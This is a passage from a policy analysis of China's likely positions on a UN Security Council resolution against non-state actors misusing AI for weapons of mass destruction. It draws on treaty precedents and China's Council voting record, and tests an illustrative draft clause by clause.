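China gave critics some reason for concern during the talks by proposing an offence of spreading false information that could cause serious social disorder. Many governments regarded the proposal as a tool for censorship. It was left out of the final text, and China signed anyway. This suggests Beijing can give up its broader ideas about online crime to obtain a treaty. Sponsors of a rule on AI misuse might hope for the same flexibility over the phrase "extremist forces".

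The convention also contains an offence that sponsors could adapt. States must outlaw making or supplying a program designed or adapted primarily for certain computer crimes, if the supplier intends somebody to use it to commit them. A similar offence for AI would cover a person who trains a model on nerve agent recipes and sells it to a sect. Like resolution 1540, it would not cover a company that publishes a general-purpose model, so sponsors would still need a separate duty on developers.

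### How well the hypothesis fits

| Case | Forum | Whose conduct it restricts | Verification | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft space treaty, 2008 and 2014 | Conference on Disarmament | States that want weapons in orbit | None; possible later protocol | Wrote it with Russia |
| Pledge against destructive satellite tests, 2022 | General Assembly | States with ground-launched missiles, including China | None | Voted against |
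| Autonomous weapons protocol | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | All parties' armed forces | Undecided | Support in principle for a narrow ban |
| Military AI declarations, 2023 to 2026 | Summits outside the UN | Armed forces, without legal force | None | Endorsed 2023; declined 2024 and 2026 |
| Human control of nuclear launch, 2024 | Talks with the United States | Chinese and American leaders, without legal force | None | Agreed |
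| Convention against Cybercrime, 2024 | General Assembly | Criminals, through national laws | Review by the parties | Co-sponsored the start; signed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Conference on Disarmament | States, their forces and their industry | International inspections | Ratified |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | General Assembly | Governments that export arms | National reports | Joined in 2020 |

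The space treaty and the Cybercrime Convention fit the hypothesis well, and the narrow definition of autonomous weapons fits it almost as well. China's absence from several other treaties also fits. It has not joined the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, both of which would restrict its army, or the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. The General Assembly convened the talks on that treaty and most developing countries supported it, so a UN forum and developing countries' support are not enough for China to accept a ban on its own weapons.

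The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, is the clearest contradiction. It bans China's forces from having a whole class of weapons and requires China to let foreign inspectors into its factories. The protocol on blinding laser weapons is a smaller contradiction. A Chinese company was advertising such a weapon in 1995, the year states agreed on the ban, and China accepted the protocol in 1998.

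China also joined the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2020, about a year after President Trump said that the United States would withdraw its signature. The treaty requires exporters to refuse arms sales that would be used for genocide or other grave crimes, so it restricts Chinese companies but doesn't restrict their American competitors in the same way. But each government judges the risks of its own sales, so China gave up little by joining and was able to look more responsible than the United States. In its 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the treaty among the binding agreements that China "strictly fulfills".

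China's 1994 proposal for a no-first-use treaty is a more ambiguous case. The five recognised nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, an idea China has returned to since. The treaty would bind China's own nuclear forces, but it would not change China's stated policy, because China has declared since 1964 that it would never use nuclear weapons first. The United States, however, would have to give up an option it has always kept.

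These cases suggest that the hypothesis is too simple, because China does accept binding limits on its own forces if the weapon matters little to its military plans and its rivals accept the same limits. Chemical weapons and blinding lasers met those conditions by the 1990s, but anti-satellite missiles and military AI do not meet them.

China has also not fully accepted every binding rule against non-state actors, although the hypothesis predicts that it would welcome them. It ratified the nuclear terrorism treaty in 2010 but opted out of the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Its response to two treaties on transporting WMD is a clearer example. China signed and later ratified a convention, agreed in Beijing in 2010, that makes it a crime to carry such weapons unlawfully by air. A 2005 protocol on crimes at sea contains a similar offence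 but also sets out how one state may board another's ship with the other state's consent, and China appears not to have joined it.

The two treaties address nearly the same danger, and neither restricts the Chinese military in its official duties. The most obvious difference is the boarding procedure, though that may not be China's only reason for refusing the protocol. Aiming an agreement on AI misuse at terrorists will therefore not be enough to win China's support. Beijing will also consider what the agreement lets other governments do when they suspect that a model on a Chinese server is helping someone build a weapon.

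## Would Beijing back, shape or block a binding text? A test clause by clause

A single resolution can combine duties China already fulfils with powers it has refused other governments since 2004, so a forecast of China's vote has to start with the individual clauses. The illustrative draft below was written for this report, and no government has proposed it. It follows the structure of resolution 1540 but goes further than a sensible sponsor would, to find where China's support would end.

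The Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter,

1. *Decides* that no State shall support a non-state actor that uses, or tries to use, artificial intelligence to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
2. *Decides* that every State shall make such use a crime under its own law, along with attempting, assisting or financing it;
3. *Decides* that every State shall report to the 1540 Committee within one year on how it has carried out this resolution;
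4. *Decides* that every State shall require developers to test their most capable models, before release, for the ability to help a non-state actor make these weapons, and to add safeguards that match the results;
5. *Decides* that every State shall control exports of model weights, biological and chemical design tools, and computing power that could help a non-state actor make these weapons;
6. *Authorises* the Committee to send inspectors to developers and data centres, *calls upon* States to intercept shipments and disable servers that supply such actors, and *decides* to impose sanctions on those who breach this resolution;
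7. *Calls upon* States that are able to do so to help others carry out this resolution, and *affirms* that it shall not hamper the peaceful use of artificial intelligence.

| Clause | China's likely response | Wording China would probably seek | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No state support | Back | "Knowingly" support; no procedure for accusing states | High |
| 2. Criminal laws | Back | "In accordance with national procedures" | High |
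| 3. Reports | Shape slightly | "Calls upon" instead of "decides"; no new body | Moderate |
| 4. Testing and safeguards | Shape heavily | "Encourages" tests by national agencies, "in light of national conditions" | Low |
| 5. Export controls | Block on computing power; shape the rest | National control lists; nothing on computing power or open weights | High on computing power, low on the rest |
| 6. Inspection, interdiction, sanctions | Block | "Cooperative action" under international law | High |
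| 7. Assistance and access | Back, and try to strengthen | A right to peaceful uses; an end to "undue restrictions" | High |

A high-confidence judgement should be right at least four times in five, a moderate-confidence one about two times in three, and a low-confidence one only slightly more often than a guess. These are rough estimates based on China's past conduct.

### Support, criminal laws, reports and assistance

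Clause 1 repeats the first paragraph of resolution 1540 (2004), which China voted for, and adds a reference to AI. It might still worry Beijing because that paragraph does not mention intent. Chinese public laboratories publish model weights, and a hostile government could argue that a state which funds such a laboratory supports whoever downloads its models. Adding the word "knowingly" would rule out that argument. The United States also funds research on open models, so it would have the same reason to want the word.

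The criminal laws in clause 2 would require little of China. It already bans biological weapons, and since 2001 its criminal code has punished the illegal manufacture and sale of poisonous or radioactive substances and pathogens, whatever tools the offender used. China has also signed the Convention against Cybercrime, which, like clause 2, works through national criminal law. Resolution 1540 lets states legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", and Chinese negotiators would presumably want that phrase again. They might also ask for the phrase "extremist forces", but they gave up a comparable demand in the cybercrime talks.

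Clause 3 would make reports compulsory, whereas in resolution 1540 the Council only "calls upon" states to submit a first report. China submitted its own in 2004, so the work involved is unlikely to be the obstacle. But it opposed major changes to the Committee's mandate in 2022, and a compulsory report could be a first step towards grading states. China would probably accept adding a paragraph on AI to the reports that states already send. It is much less certain that China would also report individual incidents.

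China would welcome clause 7 and ask for more. At the Council's September meeting on AI, Fu Cong said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, Xinhua reported. China might add a sentence against "undue restrictions" on technology, which would invite a Western veto. In 2004 it accepted a preamble sentence on peaceful uses, which suggests that it can accept less, though its complaint about chips has since made the subject far more important to it.

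### Tests before release

China has few objections in principle to a government telling AI companies what to do. In March 2026 it asked all countries to regulate AI to prevent proliferation, and in September it called for technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, according to The News International. Its technical specialists have described how somebody could use a chatbot to learn to make a weapon, and Clause 4 would make their recommendations law.

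The clause is difficult partly because Chinese companies release most of their models openly. A failed test could stop a release altogether, whereas an American company that keeps its weights private could add a filter and carry on. China would also want to know whose tests the world would use. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a remark by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them worldwide. The Fudan scholars read this as an attempt to write global norms. Beijing would probably see a testing duty based on American methods the same way.

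Beijing would find it easier to accept tests that came from the UN, and Guterres's November proposal for common evaluation methods, which Xinhua reported, could be the basis for them. Sponsors could also refer to the findings of the UN's scientific panel and leave the method to each state.

If China got the word "encourages" into the clause, the clause would add nothing to the advice China already gives companies. A more useful version would require every state to make sure that developers test for weapons knowledge, while letting national agencies choose the tests and keep the results. China might accept that if the United States did, because both countries' companies would then face the same duty. But Washington rejects international controls on AI and might refuse first, in which case China would never have to reveal its position. Confidence here is low, more because of that uncertainty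 than because of any Chinese statement.

### Exports, inspectors and sanctions

The part of clause 5 on computing power would give the American chip controls a legal basis they now lack at the UN. The Fudan article describes a reported American decision in May to let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, subject to the American revenue share and to testing in the United States. It argues that China was unlikely to accept such "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. A government that hesitates to accept chips on those terms would be very unlikely to vote for a Chapter VII duty to restrict the chips.

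China's export law makes it more flexible on specialised design tools and the weights of closed models. China has not stated a position on either, so this judgement is based on an analogy with other technologies it controls. Letting each state draw up its own list would suit China best.

China has resisted almost everything in clause 6 before. It had the word "interdict" removed from resolution 1540, and in 2026 it told the Security Council that it feared a text on armed escorts for ships would be abused. China accepts inspectors under treaties that define their rights, but clause 6 does not define them. The clause also threatens sanctions against states before the Council has heard them. Sponsors would most likely delete the clause before a vote, as the United States did with interdiction in 2004, so no veto would be recorded.

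### What China's Council votes add

China seldom casts a veto. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), the People's Republic had cast 20 by the end of 2025, compared with 155 by the Soviet Union and Russia and 94 by the United States. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), from a website on Council procedure, includes one more from April 2026, and another in September brought the total to at least 22.

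China has cast only three of its vetoes alone. In August 1972 it vetoed Bangladesh's application to join the UN, and in January 1997 it vetoed a mission of military observers to Guatemala. *China's Voting Behavior in the UN Security Council* (Shichor 2007) describes the third, which stopped the renewal of a peacekeeping force in Macedonia in February 1999. Security Council Report counts five lone vetoes, but this conflicts with its own account of a joint veto with the Soviet Union in September 1972. Guatemala and Macedonia had diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and Bangladesh had just broken away from Pakistan, China's friend. Since 2007, China has cast vetoes only together with Russia. A text on AI misuse would not involve Taiwan or accuse an ally, so China is unlikely to veto it alone.

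| Date | Draft resolution | For, against, abstaining | China's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2022 | More sanctions on North Korea | 13, 2, 0 | Veto, with Russia |
| 28 March 2024 | Renewal of the experts who monitored those sanctions | 13, 1, 1 | Abstention; Russia vetoed |
| 24 April 2024 | WMD in outer space | 13, 1, 1 | Abstention; Russia vetoed |
| 20 May 2024 | Russia's rival text on all weapons in space | 7, 7, 1 | In favour |
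| 7 April 2026 | Shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | 11, 2, 2 | Veto, with Russia |
| 17 September 2026 | Renewal of the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran | 11, 2, 2 | Veto, with Russia |

The April 2024 vote on space is the closest of these to a text on AI misuse, because the draft was a general, preventive rule about WMD and a new technology. The United States and Japan wrote it after American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia and China first proposed an amendment to cover all weapons in space, which the Council rejected (Xinhua, *Russia vetoes UN Security Council draft resolution on weapons of mass destruction*, 2024). China abstained on the draft even though its amendment had failed, and only Russia voted against it (UN News, *Russia vetoes Security Council draft resolution on a weapon-free outer space*, 2024). A month later,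 China supported a separate Russian text on all weapons, which failed 7 to 7, as the amendment had (Kuramitsu, *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution*, 2024).

China thus tried and failed to shape the text, but still did not vote against it. In a *Joint Statement by the U.S. and Japan at the UN Security Council* (2024), the two countries treated the abstention as siding with Russia and accused China of preferring to play "junior partner to Russia" rather than uphold non-proliferation. The abstention is limited evidence of China's position because Russia was going to stop the draft anyway. China gave up nothing by abstaining, and nobody can tell how it would have voted if its vote had been decisive.

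The two vetoes over Iran in 2026 are more directly relevant to Chapter VII. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. In April Bahrain led work on a draft to protect shipping there. China said it vetoed the draft because it ignored the root causes of the conflict, and because its language on one-sided condemnation and armed escorts was open to misinterpretation or abuse, according to CGTN's *China, Russia veto UN draft on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). UN News' *Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador had complained that the draft would give "political and legal cover" to Iran's attackers.

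The sponsors had already weakened the text before China vetoed it. Fung and Ghiselli (2026), in *Iran Crisis Puts China's UN Diplomacy to the Test*, call it "watered-down" and attribute the veto to pragmatism and domestic pressure. If they are right, we should be careful about inferring a legal doctrine from the veto. Either way, softer wording on the use of force might not keep China from blocking clause 6.

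The September draft, proposed by the United States, would have kept a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran for another year. Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of those sanctions in 2025 through "snapback", a procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement. Russia and China vetoed the draft, while Somalia and Pakistan abstained, according to Lederer (2026), in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. Russia argued that the 2015 arrangements had expired and that the meeting had no legal basis, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

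China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, later called the snapback "flawed both legally and procedurally" and said the vote was meant to protect diplomacy. He said that Iran has a right to peaceful nuclear energy but must not develop nuclear weapons, and that China used its veto with "utmost caution", according to China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026).

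These votes do not amount to a rejection of Chapter VII, since China voted for the original sanctions on Iran under it in 2006 and 2010. In 2024 China abstained on a very similar panel for North Korea, and it accepts the sanctions on that country as valid. It seems to object when a measure singles out a friendly state, might justify force, or rests on a procedure it disputes. China also prefers weaker instruments where it can get them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China, Russia Veto US Bid at UN to Punish North Korea* reports that in 2022 both countries said they would have preferred a non-binding statement to new sanctions. Clauses 1 to 3 name no country and authorise no force, so they avoid most of these objections.

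Blocking them would also embarrass China. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, and UN News' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes how China had to defend the September vote there. China could say then that it was protecting diplomacy with Iran, but it would have trouble explaining to the Assembly why it had stopped a text against terrorists with biological weapons.

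### Would China accept a narrow text?

A narrow text would keep clauses 1, 2 and 7 and a softer version of clause 3. The argument that China would accept it starts with its self-interest. An epidemic or a stolen nuclear device could harm China as badly as it could any other country, and China has told the Council that it wants to stop non-state actors from using AI for proliferation. It also has reason to want rules that require weaker states nearby to act.

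Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, doubts that this interest guides Beijing's policy. He led work on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published in May 2026 shortly before Trump met Xi, he argued that China's priorities on AI come mainly from fear of falling further behind the United States, and much less from fear of non-state actors. He put China eight months behind. As part of his evidence, he says the Chinese side complained about chip controls at the 2024 Geneva talks.

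McGuire also argues from history that Beijing would refuse limits on its ability to catch up and would probably break any it accepted. He writes that prominent strategists in China's army see arms control as a "struggle" in which strong states defend their lead, and that they partly blame the Soviet Union's decline on its concessions to Washington. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and China has never been through anything like it. He therefore wants the United States to tighten export controls until its lead grows to 18 or 24 months, and then negotiate.

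Much of this is plausible, but McGuire's argument concerns agreements that restrict what China can build, and a narrow text restricts nothing that a Chinese company wants to do. He accepts that a biological weapon made with AI by a non-state actor could be catastrophic for both countries, and a government can vote for a measure that requires little of it even when the danger is not its main concern. His argument counts much more heavily against clauses 4 and 5. It also helps explain why China would distrust clause 5, since he openly recommends export controls to widen the American lead.

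The Fudan scholars counter that Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors moved the dialogue away from military rivalry and towards "a mutually acceptable narrative of shared threat". They dispute how far behind China is, citing a Stanford University report in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on one benchmark in March 2026. But they call chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the talks, which concedes part of McGuire's point about priorities. Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences warned in September that terrorists could use open models to produce dangerous materials. His warning is better evidence that the danger itself worries people in Beijing's policy institutes, though neither he nor the Fudan scholars speak for the government.

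Mark Esposito takes a position between the two in the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*. He accepts McGuire's account of what drives Beijing but finds "a narrower space for genuine convergence" on non-state actors. He wonders whether the shared danger will produce institutions or just more inconclusive talks, partly because the American position is vague. When a reporter asked Trump whether the guardrails he had discussed with Xi covered biological, nuclear or cyber risks, he answered, "Could be, yeah." Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Her argument has less force against a narrow text, which would hardly count as aggressive action.

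The text would also require little of China, which already has most of the necessary laws and would not have to let anyone inspect how it applies them. Critics see this as a problem because China has often been slow to act against its own suppliers of weapons-related goods. American officials complained for years about Li Fangwei, a businessman also known as Karl Lee, whom they accused of supplying Iran's missile programme. The US Justice Department charged him in 2014 with using front companies to evade sanctions. In October 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two companies in Shenzhen that it accused of supplying parts for drones and missiles to the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen.

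The Li case concerns sales to a state, which other rules cover. The Houthis are a non-state actor, but the parts were for conventional weapons. The accusations also come from a rival government, and China rejects American sanctions on its companies as unlawful. China has sometimes acted, as in 2016, when its police investigated Dandong Hongxiang, a trading company that the United States then charged with helping a sanctioned North Korean bank. Even so, the record suggests that Beijing enforces export rules most firmly when its own interests or strong diplomatic pressure require it. That makes its vote for a narrow text easier to get but less valuable.

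The argument also relies on China's past willingness to let the Council make general law against terrorists. Many developing countries resent such laws, and their votes could defeat a text or give China a reason to hesitate. But they do not all agree. According to The News International, Liberia's ambassador told the Council in September that technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", but warned against regulating AI too much or too little. He did not endorse a binding rule, but sponsors could start from his view. They would still need to consult states outside the Council before settling the wording.

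Beijing also worries about precedent, because if the Council makes one law about AI, its members may propose another that covers testing or chips. China's veto is an adequate safeguard, since it could block any later text. Developing countries without a veto would have more reason to worry.

Russia is the larger obstacle. Its veto would defeat the text however China voted, and China might then abstain and avoid taking a position, as it did on space in 2024. But Russia voted for resolution 1540 and its 2022 renewal, and its deputy ambassador said in September that states should decide on AI controls at national level, which fits reasonably well with a text that relies on national laws. Russia would be more likely to object to new work for the Committee's experts, or to use the vote as leverage in another dispute.

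If the United States and Russia had already agreed to a narrow text, there is perhaps a four in five chance that China would let it pass, most likely by voting for it. Without that agreement, China would have little reason to commit itself early. The chance falls to perhaps one in four if the text keeps clause 4 as a firm duty, and close to zero if it includes the provisions on computing power in clause 5 or the inspectors and sanctions in clause 6.

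### Three routes to a rule

All three available routes go through the UN and can rely on national laws, as China wants. They differ mainly in how far they meet its other conditions (a voice for developing countries and broad consensus) and in what China could do if it disliked the result.

A new Security Council resolution would give sponsors a binding text soonest, but it would fit China's conditions least well, because only fifteen states would vote on it and the rest could at best speak in an open debate. China has accepted Council laws made this way, but that was before it built its AI diplomacy around giving developing countries a say. China could let the resolution pass and still say that the Council should leave the wider governance of AI to others.

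The 2027 review of resolution 1540 would be the most comfortable route for China in practice. China made its only direct request about AI and proliferation in the 1540 process, and it could stop any recommendation by objecting in the Committee. Non-members can contribute, as they did in open consultations during the 2022 review. A modest recommendation would ask states to explain in their reports how their existing laws apply to AI. This would create no duty, but it would show which governments already consider AI covered and which see a gap. The Committee tends to avoid disputed subjects, so it could easily leave out even that.

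Starting in the General Assembly suits China's stated conditions best. All 193 members could vote on the wording, developing countries would have a majority, and adoption without a vote would meet almost any definition of broad consensus. A paragraph on AI could be added to India's annual resolution on terrorists and WMD in the autumn of 2027. It would have to leave out chips, open source and access to technology to keep the resolution's usual consensus, and American opposition would remain an obstacle.

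The drawback is that China could welcome the Assembly's paragraph, call it the proper expression of UN-centred governance and see no need for the Council to make it binding. Sponsors could limit this risk by preparing the same wording for the 1540 review, which is due to finish at about the same time. They could also ask China, before the Assembly votes, whether it would support that wording in a Council resolution in 2028.
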